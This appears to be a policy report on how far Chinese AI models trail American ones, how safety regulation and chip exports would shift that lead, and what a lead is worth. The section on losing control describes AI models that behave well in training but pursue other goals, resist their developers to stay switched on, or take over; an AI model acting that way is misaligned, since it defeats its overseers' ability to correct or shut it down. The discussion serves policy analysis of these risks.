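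Whether a model is cheaper than its rival can depend on the task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task on its main index, about half of Opus 4.8's $1.80. On AA-Briefcase, however, K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

Most testers give each model the same amount of text to read and write, not the same amount of money. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (from Britain's AISI, July 2026) estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. Some of those extra attempts might succeed, and an estimate based on equal amounts of text leaves them out.

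The American lead is much larger when measured by computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) compares Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

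These ratios don't convert into months. K3 came close to the frontier on some tasks although its developer had far less computing power than its American competitors. But a country with more chips can run more copies of a model, serve more users and try more experiments for the next one. China could therefore be three months behind in released models while having a seventh of the computing power.

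### Cyber estimates and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Estimates agree much more closely when researchers measure the same skill. In July AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, in line with CAISI's cyber estimate. On a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

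Later results are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that lag for its successor, GLM-5.3, on Epoch's cyber index. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), likened the model's ability to build attacks to that of Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's October model with an American model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

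This background helps explain K3's poor result in July. Hacking ability had jumped unusually far that April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a model only a few months behind could score far below them. K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. It reached step 17 of 32 in the company network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

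Moonshot then closed much of this gap in three months. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81% on a hacking test, up from 33% for K3, and would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot hadn't removed cyberattack material from its training. These are the developer's own figures, but AISI's December result suggests the improvement was real. The figures also show that a low score can reflect a developer's decision rather than a lack of ability.

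On general ability, Raschka found that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model and its score had not changed. It had 337 points on the Progress Index, level with Claude Fable 5.1, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. On Artificial Analysis's other index, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. In April, the best open-weight models had trailed by six points. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in that index between versions, so these figures do not show that the gap doubled.

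### Objections to CAISI's figures

CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro was far longer than most others, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to lead. Outsiders also can't repeat the whole evaluation, because some of its questions are private. CAISI's best defence is that it chose its tests in advance. It has also published results that favour Chinese models, such as the short lag it found for GLM-5.2 in cyber, which the British institute's separate tests supported.

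A more technical objection is that the estimate depends on which American model counts as equal to DeepSeek's. In the comments on *How far behind are open models*, a reader matched V4 Pro either with a group of models that included Opus 4.5, for a gap of five months, or with Grok 4 and GPT-5-Pro, for a gap of eight to nine months. The post's author accepted both matches as reasonable, at different score thresholds. CAISI's result is within this range, at the long end. CAISI combines all its results first, so it doesn't have to judge thresholds one by one.

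The joint cyber evaluation of K3 deserves more caution. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests, and they estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The 76% average also describes a few unnamed American models, chosen because they were the best at this. The institutes called the results preliminary and gave K3 a wider margin of error than the other models. They didn't claim that K3 was behind in general ability, or by any number of months.

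### Old forecasts

Eric Schmidt predicted in 2017 that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. For the most capable language models, the first two predictions were wrong. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had no Chinese equal for 14 months, and at the end of 2025 CAISI still found Kimi K2 Thinking behind the leading American models. But Schmidt didn't name a measure, so someone defending his predictions could choose a different one, such as patents. In July 2023, a defence industry association used patents to claim that the United States was falling behind China in core science, according to the AI Now Institute timeline.

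A forecast from June 2026 was much easier to check. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) drew a straight line through the shrinking lag of open models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. On that date, the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind on the Progress Index and more than ten points behind on the index Dborin had used. Dborin had doubted the line from the start. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed at just under five months for the whole period.

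scaling01 made two kinds of forecast in July. One was that Moonshot would reach Mythos Preview's estimated Epoch score of 161 around 23 December 2026, with a 90% range from early November to late February. Z.AI was due about a week later. In cyber skills GLM-5.3 got there early, in September, but a single skill can't settle a forecast about general ability. Reaching 161 would no longer mean parity either, since Bogaart and colleagues reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174.

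In the other, less formal forecast, scaling01 expected that if Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, nobody would be talking about China catching up. Fable 5.1 came out at the start of September, and K3.1 Pro matched it on the Progress Index about nine weeks later.

People disagree about the past trend. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* described K3 as the closest that open models had come to the frontier since DeepSeek R1, and *How far behind are open models* also found the smallest gap around R1's release. Raschka, however, put R1 130 days behind and K3 only 95. So far, the forecast that the lag would stay at a few months has been more accurate than the predictions that China would win or that the Americans would pull away.

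### What a sound estimate has to state

Anyone who publishes a figure for the lead should give the following.

1. The quantity. Months, index points, percentages of a score and shares of computing power can't stand in for one another.
2. The direction, backward-looking or forward-looking.
3. The date. K3.1 Pro's lag grew by 29 days in 29 days.
4. The models on both sides, and whether unreleased models count.
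5. The tests, including who ran them, who could see the questions, and what safeguards and budgets applied.
6. The uncertainty, including the effect of choosing other tests and not only the margin of error on one score.
7. The funder. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), for example, comes from an organisation that promotes open models. Its headline figure is that the best one trails by three points at 60% of the price, though it also reports a lag of 4.4 months on the length of tasks that models can complete.
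8. The result that would refute it. Dborin's forecast named an index and a day, so anyone could check it, while Schmidt's named only a year.

Among the estimates for 2026, AISI's July figure of four to seven months comes closest to meeting this standard. AISI limited the estimate to cyber skills, named the models on both sides and described two kinds of test. It also warned that its method probably underestimated open models slightly, because it hadn't tried to get the best performance from them. AISI didn't say in advance what result would prove the estimate wrong, but it promised to keep testing new models, and readers could use its December evaluation to check whether the gap had changed.

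## How much oversight would change the lead

The argument against AI rules assumes that they would slow the leader more than the follower. How much more depends on what a rule does. Safety tests make a model more expensive to train, and an approval process delays its release. A law on how hospitals or employers use AI may slow adoption without affecting the models, while a cap or a pause slows development directly. Rules could plausibly shorten the lead by anything from a few days to its full length.

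### Rules that add cost

In late 2025, Scott Alexander, an American blogger who favours safety regulation, estimated the cost of light rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten. These rules included disclosure laws like California's SB 53 and tests of whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon. He estimated that two non-profits that do similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively, and he allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Training a model like GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

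People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected to be the next demands.

He started from an American advantage of ten times China's computing power, which he took to be worth one to two years. If safety rules add 2% to the cost of training, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times as large as China's instead of ten times (10/1.02). To turn this into time, suppose that every doubling of compute buys the same number of months of progress. Then

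months lost = T × log(c) / log(10)

where T is the number of months that the tenfold advantage is worth and c is the factor by which costs rise. With c = 1.02, the loss is 0.86% of T. That is about three days if the advantage is worth one year, and six days if it is worth two.

These inputs are rough. Alexander's insiders are anonymous, and some estimates put the compute advantage closer to fivefold, which would raise the loss to between four and nine days. Most measured leads are shorter than a year, which would reduce the loss. None of this changes the answer much. On Alexander's figures, training costs would have to rise by at least 10% to shorten the lead by a month.

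A better objection is that rules accumulate. Alexander considers a case in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and ten such rules follow. If each rule raises costs by 10%, total costs rise 2.6-fold, the compute advantage falls below fourfold, and the lead shrinks by five to ten months. People who oppose a modest law because they expect many more to follow therefore have a real argument, though it concerns the later laws. Alexander replies that a small rule now might prevent larger ones, because governments tend to overreact after a disaster, as they did with aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

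Fixed costs also weigh more on small companies. A $25 million testing programme adds 0.1% to the cost of a $25 billion training run but 25% to that of a $100 million one, the threshold in SB 1047. This is a good reason to exempt smaller developers, but it matters less for the national lead, which depends on the companies with the largest budgets.

### The comparison with chip sales

Alexander compares these costs with the effect of selling American chips to China. His figures come from the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which estimates how much new computing power each country would get in 2026 under different export policies for Nvidia's planned B30A chip.

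| Policy | American advantage in new compute, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sales banned, no smuggling | 31 times |
| Sales banned, smuggling continues | 11 to 12 times |
| Conservative B30A sales | about 4 times |
| Most aggressive sales by all American chip makers | China ahead by 1.1 times |

Alexander describes the danger as the advantage falling from between ten- and thirtyfold to about twofold. By the same formula, a fall from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by 70%, or about 8 to 17 months, which is some 80 times the loss from the 2% rise in training costs. Even a fall to the fourfold advantage under conservative sales would shorten it by five to ten months.

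These ratios cover chips bought in a single year, so each country's total computing power would change more slowly, and the full loss would come only if sales continued. Still, the difference is so large that anyone who opposes a testing law to protect the lead ought to be far more worried about chip exports. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is older than the B30A but still powerful. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argued that export rules should protect America's lead in total compute instead of just keeping China's chips a generation behind. The number of chips sold matters a great deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasted sales of a few hundred thousand H200-class chips with sales of several million, and cited an estimate that China would buy more than two million in a year if it could.

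Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. Safety advocates want chips to carry tags that let governments check their location, which would also make smuggling harder. If the tags ended smuggling, the advantage in new compute would rise from about 12-fold to 31-fold. By the same formula, that increase would add five to ten months to the lead if it lasted. Enforcement would never be that good, but even a small part of this gain would exceed the loss that Alexander estimates the tags would cause.

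### Rules that add delay

A company can't make up for a compulsory waiting period by spending more, as it can for an extra test. If Congress made the June 2026 order's voluntary 30-day access period compulsory and banned any release until it ended, the delay would be at least five times as long as the time lost to the 2% rise in costs.

The delay grows with each model only if the developer has to wait for approval before working on the next one. If it can keep training the next model during the review, every American release comes out 30 days later than it otherwise would, and the lead in released models shrinks by one month in total. The company's own researchers could still use the new model during the review. If work on the next model has to wait, a developer that needed six months for each model would take seven, and lose about 1.7 months a year.

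Reviews can also take much longer than 30 days. Abiri cites the Food and Drug Administration as an encouraging example, because its median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. Companies now pay fees that fund the reviews, and the agency works to fixed deadlines. But ten months is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI. An "FDA for AI" that took as long as the FDA does could leave the newest American models unreleased while Chinese developers released equally good ones. An AI agency wouldn't need to be that slow, but a law that sets no deadline would allow it to be.

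Oversight could also take up staff time that companies may not be able to replace by spending more. Alexander mentions that Mark Zuckerberg offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion, which suggests that the best ones are very hard to replace. If a rule took up 5% of their time, it could slow research by up to 5%, or 18 days a year. Lawyers and specialist testers can do much of the compliance work, so the slowdown would probably be smaller.

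Conflicting state laws could multiply these costs. A company can use the same test results in California and New York, so the second law should cost it much less than the first. But if the two states define a dangerous incident differently or set different deadlines, the company may need two procedures. Alexander's 1% figure covers a group of very similar bills and leaves out this problem.

### Rules on the people who use AI

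Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, was aimed mainly at users. A school, hospital or employer that used AI to make important decisions would have to assess every year whether the system discriminated against people. It would also have to tell the people affected and let them appeal. Alexander thinks rules like these could harm America's position more than safety tests do, because they fall on small organisations that may decide not to use AI.

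A law of this kind would barely affect a lead measured in test scores, but it could matter a lot if China is competing mainly on adoption. Alexander imagines that America has the better model but uses it mostly to answer questions, while China uses a weaker one to help run factories and schools. He doesn't estimate how much adoption the Colorado law would prevent, and says the burden is hard to measure.

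Rules for users can also have the opposite effect. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay from 2023, gives the example of American credit cards. In 1974 Congress limited how much customers could lose to fraud. People trusted cards more, and the card networks, which now had to bear the losses, developed an early commercial use of neural networks to detect suspicious purchases. A hospital might adopt AI sooner if the law made clear who was responsible for the AI's mistakes. But the Colorado law added duties for users instead of protecting them as the credit card law did, so the example is a better argument for clear liability than for annual assessments.

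### Evidence from other industries

Abiri argues that well-designed regulation costs little and often speeds up innovation. Most of his evidence comes from outside AI, and some of it doesn't support a conclusion that strong.

In Britain, the financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which selected firms test new products under supervision. It cut authorisation time by 40% compared with the regulator's usual process, and participating firms raised 15% more funding. But the 40% figure doesn't compare the sandbox with having no regulator, and the fall in drug review times has the same limitation. Both are good evidence that regulators can become faster, but they don't show that regulation makes companies faster.

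The environmental evidence is stronger on innovation. Abiri says an analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental rules consistently encourage it, and he credits California's electric vehicle mandate with helping to create Tesla. Another review he cites concluded more modestly that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. The innovation also tended to be in areas the rules targeted, such as cleaner cars. AI rules might similarly lead to better safety testing and monitoring without producing more capable models any sooner.

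His evidence on AI is thin. IBM reported that applying common standards for the origin of its data cut by 58% the time needed to clear outside data for use. That is a company's account of its own programme, and a licensing law would make very different demands. He also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called clear regulation the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets, which include cryptocurrencies.

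Abiri acknowledges that badly designed rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages or credit lines. The act was far broader than any of the AI bills Alexander discusses, but it shows how far a law's effects can spread beyond its main target, in this case risk-taking on Wall Street.

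Anu Bradford, a law professor whom Abiri cites, explains Europe's weakness in technology less by the rules often blamed for it than by shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets. If she is right, Europe would still be behind with lighter technology rules. This is a reason to doubt that regulation usually decides who leads, though an American legislator couldn't use it to estimate how many days a particular law would take off the lead.

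### The rules Chinese developers already face

China already regulated its AI companies when David Sacks wrote in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, that Biden's executive order had held American companies back and that China would obviously not have done the same to its own. Since August 2023, China had required its developers to pass security assessments before offering generative AI to the public. It had begun regulating recommendation algorithms in 2022, and Navigating AI Risks points out that its 2021 crackdown on technology companies had cut their market value by about $1 trillion.

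Abiri says that the assessment under the generative AI rules delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months, but that most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. Both may be true, since ERNIE Bot was one of the first. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. The process seems to have become routine, and developers can keep improving a model while they wait.

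China's rules are good evidence against the claim that Chinese developers face no restrictions. But they wouldn't offset any delay from a new American rule, because today's measured lead already reflects whatever delay the Chinese rules cause.

### What happens if the leader slows down

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people planning a slowdown should ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, based on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels.

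A simple model shows why the division matters. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Let the leader's normal speed be 1, meaning one month of progress per month, and let the follower's speed be

h + kg

where h is the speed at which the follower can advance without copying the leader, g is the gap in months, and k is the extra speed the follower gains for each month that it is behind. The larger the gap, the more there is to copy.

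Suppose the gap is steady at eight months, so the follower is also moving at speed 1. If h is 0.5, copying must provide the other 0.5, and k is 0.5/8, or 0.0625. If the leader then slows to 0.7, the follower starts to catch up, but it has less to copy as the gap shrinks, so it slows down too. The gap eventually settles at 3.2 months, where 0.5 + 0.0625g = 0.7. After a year it is still about 5.5 months. If the leader instead stops completely, the follower draws level in about 11 months and can then pass it.

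The results are very different for other values of h, with k adjusted each time to keep the starting gap steady at eight months.

| Follower's own speed (h) | Leader slows to 0.7 | Leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gap settles at 5.6 months | Follower never draws level |
| 0.5 | Gap settles at 3.2 months | Level after about 11 months |
| 0.8 | Level after about 44 months | Level after about 9 months |
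| 1 | Level after about 27 months | Level after 8 months |

The leader stays in front as long as it moves faster than h. If h = 0, the follower depends entirely on copying, so it can get close to the leader but never pass it. If h = 1, the follower learns nothing from the leader, and the usual warning about slowing down is right.

In the model, a gradual slowdown is also safer for the lead than a pause that causes the same total delay. With h = 0.5, American developers could gain one extra year for safety research by working at speed 0.7 for 40 months, and they would still be about 3.6 months ahead at the end. If they instead stopped for 12 months, the follower would overtake them just before they started again.

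A limit on the size of training runs could also shorten the lead substantially. Under the formula used for Alexander's estimate, holding American runs to half the size they would otherwise reach would shorten it by about four to seven months, not counting any effect on the follower. If the limit stayed fixed while runs would otherwise have kept growing, the reduction would increase every year.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result. The Chinese government might spend more on AI if it saw a chance to take the lead, which would raise h. American companies might slow their public releases more than their internal research, which would give Chinese developers less to copy while leaving the true American lead much the same. *America First* suggests this as a way for American companies to pace the frontier and still keep their advantage. This approach would make the lead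 harder for outsiders to measure and wouldn't reduce the dangers of models that companies use internally.

A pause by both countries would avoid the immediate problem, and most people who want a pause ask for a mutual one. But Alexander notes that China could keep building up its chip industry while both sides stopped training models. China would be in a stronger position when the pause ended, unless the agreement also covered chips.

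### How far Chinese progress depends on the United States

Chinese developers depend on American chips. The Institute for Progress wrote in October 2025 that they trained their models overwhelmingly on American hardware. It estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 1–2% of American production, adjusted for chip power. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained processor parts from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The Hudson Institute says Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, is still behind Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022.

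But this dependence wouldn't make China slow down along with the United States. A Chinese company that already has American chips can keep using them even if American developers slow down. In the model, those chips are part of h, even though tilmanr and Schaeffer count smuggled ones as American-derived. American officials can lower h by restricting chips, but a slowdown in American AI development wouldn't lower it.

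Distillation does fit the copying part of the model, because a Chinese developer gains less from an American model as its own model approaches the same level. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation could reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. When DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a graduate-level science test and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%, compared with 72% for R1. If distillation saves a developer two-thirds of its compute, that saving is worth about six to eleven months by Alexander's conversion.

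Epoch AI expects copying ideas to matter less, because American developers can copy Chinese research too. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models. The follower model omits this borrowing, so it may slightly overstate how well the leader would do alone.

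*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese developers would not slow down much without outputs from American models. The developers use distilled data mainly to get a model started. The large gains come later, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model makes its own attempts and learns from the successful ones. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 this way without any starter data, though the process was less efficient. Chinese companies could also pay their own experts to write training examples, as American companies already do, but distillation is cheaper.

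Zyphra uses distillation, so the author has firsthand experience with it. The article shows that developers have alternatives, but not how much time they would lose by switching. Epoch AI also thinks that Chinese developers need to do much of the reinforcement learning themselves. Both accounts imply that h is well above zero.

The scale of the copying is easier to document than its effect. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the group that Eric Schmidt chairs, collects Anthropic's accusations against four Chinese companies. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. The number of exchanges does not seem to determine how close a company gets to the frontier, since the models that caused the greatest alarm in Washington were DeepSeek's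 R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. But the figures are minimums from different periods, they cover only Claude, and a few well-chosen exchanges may be more useful than many ordinary ones.

The timing also fits poorly with a US official's claim to Reuters that distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. A chart in SCSP's report shows the gap on Epoch's index falling from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then widening to nine by November 2025. American security agencies date the large distillation campaigns to at least late 2024. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the documented campaigns, and the gap grew during their first year. However, Chinese developers could have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown more without the copying. SCSP warns that benchmark results can't separate the effects of Chinese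 engineering from those of distillation.

A stricter American policy may provide better evidence. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. If that lag tripled within a year, it would suggest that Chinese developers had relied heavily on American help. But it wouldn't show how they would respond to an American slowdown unless researchers could separate the effect of losing access to American models from the effect of having fewer chips.

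## What a lead of a few months is worth

People who agree on the size of the American lead can still disagree about what a month of it is worth, and so about whether a rule that shortens it by a month is justified. Suppose, as an invented example, that a one-month delay raises the chance that China builds a decisive AI system first by two percentage points and lowers the chance that humans lose control of such a system by one point. The delay is worthwhile only if losing control is more than twice as bad as China building it first. Most of the disagreement is about the real numbers.

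### If AI speeds up AI research

The best-known case for the value of a short lead is *The free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, which former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and build better successors at an accelerating pace, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. Within months, systems at roughly human level could become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any person. The leading country could then put billions of them to work on military technology, and robot factories would build the weapons they designed. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors, tiny drones and missile defences could even let that country destroy a rival's nuclear forces, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

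He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. How long a lead in AI would give the same advantage depends on how much AI speeds up research. If one year of AI-driven research achieves as much as s years at the old pace, then

lead needed = (20 to 30 years) / s

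Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, so s is a little over 10 and the lead needed is roughly two to three years. At that speed, an eight-month lead is worth about seven years of ordinary progress, which is useful but much less than the coalition had. Eight months would be enough only if s were at least 30. However, he thinks "mere months" could be decisive if the explosion is very rapid, for instance because the first superintelligence could shut down other countries' armed forces by hacking them.

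The argument also assumes that the leader can keep its models secret. A rival that steals the finished model catches up at once. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) put AI companies at only level two or three of RAND's five security levels, and doubt that the companies could soon stop a capable state from stealing their models. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft would be easy, which is why he wants much tighter security at the laboratories.

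Finally, the leader has to turn its models into weapons and use them, or credibly threaten to, before the rival's own AI catches up. The rival might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres first. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems aren't networked, so even a very advanced AI might be unable to disable them. They also argue that a victory would last only if the leader conquered the rival, destroyed its ability to do AI research or forced it into permanent submission. A government that wouldn't do any of these things would lose much of its advantage once the rival had its own intelligence explosion.

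This argument is about the lead at the start of the intelligence explosion, which may depend more on computing power than on today's models. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could get enough chips and might win by building power stations faster. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) instead forecasts that Huawei's output will remain far below Nvidia's, and argues that more compute leads to better algorithms because researchers can run more experiments. If Anthropic is right, a testing law that delayed American labs by a month would leave their main advantage, compute, in place.

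Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's whole argument could still support a law that shortened the lead by a month if the lead were two years, since 23 months would remain. If the lead were two months, the law would use up half of it.

### If use matters more than the best model

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, and argued that this wouldn't be decisive. The prediction was too early, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The commentary compares AI systems to virtual employees. A country with limited compute can still train one excellent model, but it can't run as many copies of it across its economy. The United States was far ahead in total computing power.

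The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) also treats widespread use of AI as the source of power, but suggests that China may be years ahead because it has already put AI into factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. The two accounts differ because chips limit how much AI a country could use, while Stimson's examples concern how much it does use.

A country with an older model can gain more from AI if more of its workers use it. Suppose the best model saves each user ten hours of work a week, and a model eight months older saves eight. If 30% of workers in the first country use the best model, the average saving across all its workers is three hours a week. If 50% of workers in the second country use the older model, the average is four. To match that, the first country would need to raise its share of users to 40%, which a newer model wouldn't do by itself.

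The same reasoning applies less well to military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubted that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this account, armed forces need large numbers of weapons, which take time to build. But Anthropic argues that a government could start using a new hacking or autonomous targeting capability within weeks. Hacking is the clearest exception, since a small team with the best model could do great damage even if hardly anyone else in the country used AI.

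A lead would matter much to the wider economy only if it lasted longer than firms take to adopt a new model, which is probably years. Someone who holds this view has little reason to oppose a one-month review of new models and more reason to worry about rules that discourage hospitals and factories from using the models they already have.

### If the winner can't control what it builds

Both of these arguments assume that whoever builds the most powerful system will control it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing makes such control less likely. It describes three risks for a country that races: its rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the AI.

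The loss of control could happen even if the system had no malice. Developers reward a model's behavior but know little about the reasons for it, so a model that behaves well in training may pursue different goals later. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system has more resources and stays switched on, so a superintelligent system might resist its developers whatever its goal was. If that happened, it would make little difference to Americans whether the system was built in the United States or China.

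Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing on grounds of national self-interest, and at first they grant that advanced AI would give its owner a decisive advantage. Even then, they see several ways the winner could suffer a catastrophe. Its own AI could take over, a small group could misuse an obedient system, a frightened rival could start a war, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions that they no longer governed themselves. Technical work on alignment, which means getting AI to act as its developers intend, directly addresses only the first of these. Preventing the others also takes laws and agreements, and better AI can speed up negotiations between governments only so much. Racing also leaves less time for the technical work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

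A bigger lead could make war more likely. A country that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to strike while it still can, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the early incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous". Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, but they reply that a government might attack anyway if it feared the countermeasures would fail.

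Much depends on whether American restraint would affect China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think each side is less likely to race if the other holds back, but they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race anyway. In 2025 they saw little sign of a true race, since governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open. Rendall and colleagues also found no clear public sign in 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence. This evidence can't rule out a secret programme, and the evidence from open models may be weakening, because Anthropic reported in May that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping more of their best models closed.

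Making a lead a few months longer or shorter would hardly change the case against racing. A lead of several years might change it, if the leader used the time to make its systems safe and the rival didn't attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario project, prefers that no one gain an overwhelming lead. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes his proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. The agreement would delay superintelligence until around 2040 and let companies in several countries reach similar levels of AI capability.

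### Spending the lead on safety

People who worry about losing control of AI can also want a large lead, because the leader could use it to slow down. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "cash in" part of its lead during an intelligence explosion, perhaps by pausing for six months to make sure that its systems are safe. A country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after that pause, but he sees no room for safety if the lead is only two months.

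A lead may also help in negotiations. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the lead over China to gain time and increase American leverage. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in May 2026 that the two countries could set up a protocol on AI safety only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026).

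Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that strong international cooperation could provide ten years for safety work and a committed American government one to three years. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. His estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7% in the most favourable case to 75% in the least favourable. The cases with more time also have governments or companies that care more about safety, so extra time alone doesn't explain the difference in risk.

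The best time to use the lead may come later. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead. The company would keep going until its AI systems could do AI research and safety work themselves, and then pause. With their help, it could get more safety work done in each month of the pause than it could in a month today. It would also keep some of its lead, because the systems would need time to build safe successors. This is a reasonable argument against a law that would use up a month of the lead now. But it assumes that someone will be able and willing to order the pause, and a country that rejects every rule to protect its lead may have nobody with the power to order one.

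Competition among American companies may also keep them from using a lead over China to work on safety. Suppose the leading American company is eight months ahead of China but only two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. If it pauses for six months, the competitor overtakes it after two months and can then decide how careful to be.

Some people inside the companies describe their situation similarly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026) reported that executives and researchers increasingly felt unable to slow down safely on their own. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The ai2040 plan discusses an option in which the leader stops and gives its safety research to whoever overtakes it, but predicts that chief executives would resist.

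A law that bound every American developer would keep a careful company from being overtaken by its American rivals, so anyone who wants to preserve the lead for the sake of safety has a reason to support some forms of oversight. The government would still have to want to use the extra time for safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration does.

The lead needed depends on how long the safety work takes, which nobody knows. An eight-month lead is plenty if the work takes four months. If it takes ten years, even a two-year lead wouldn't be enough, and only an agreement with China could provide the time.

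### Warning time

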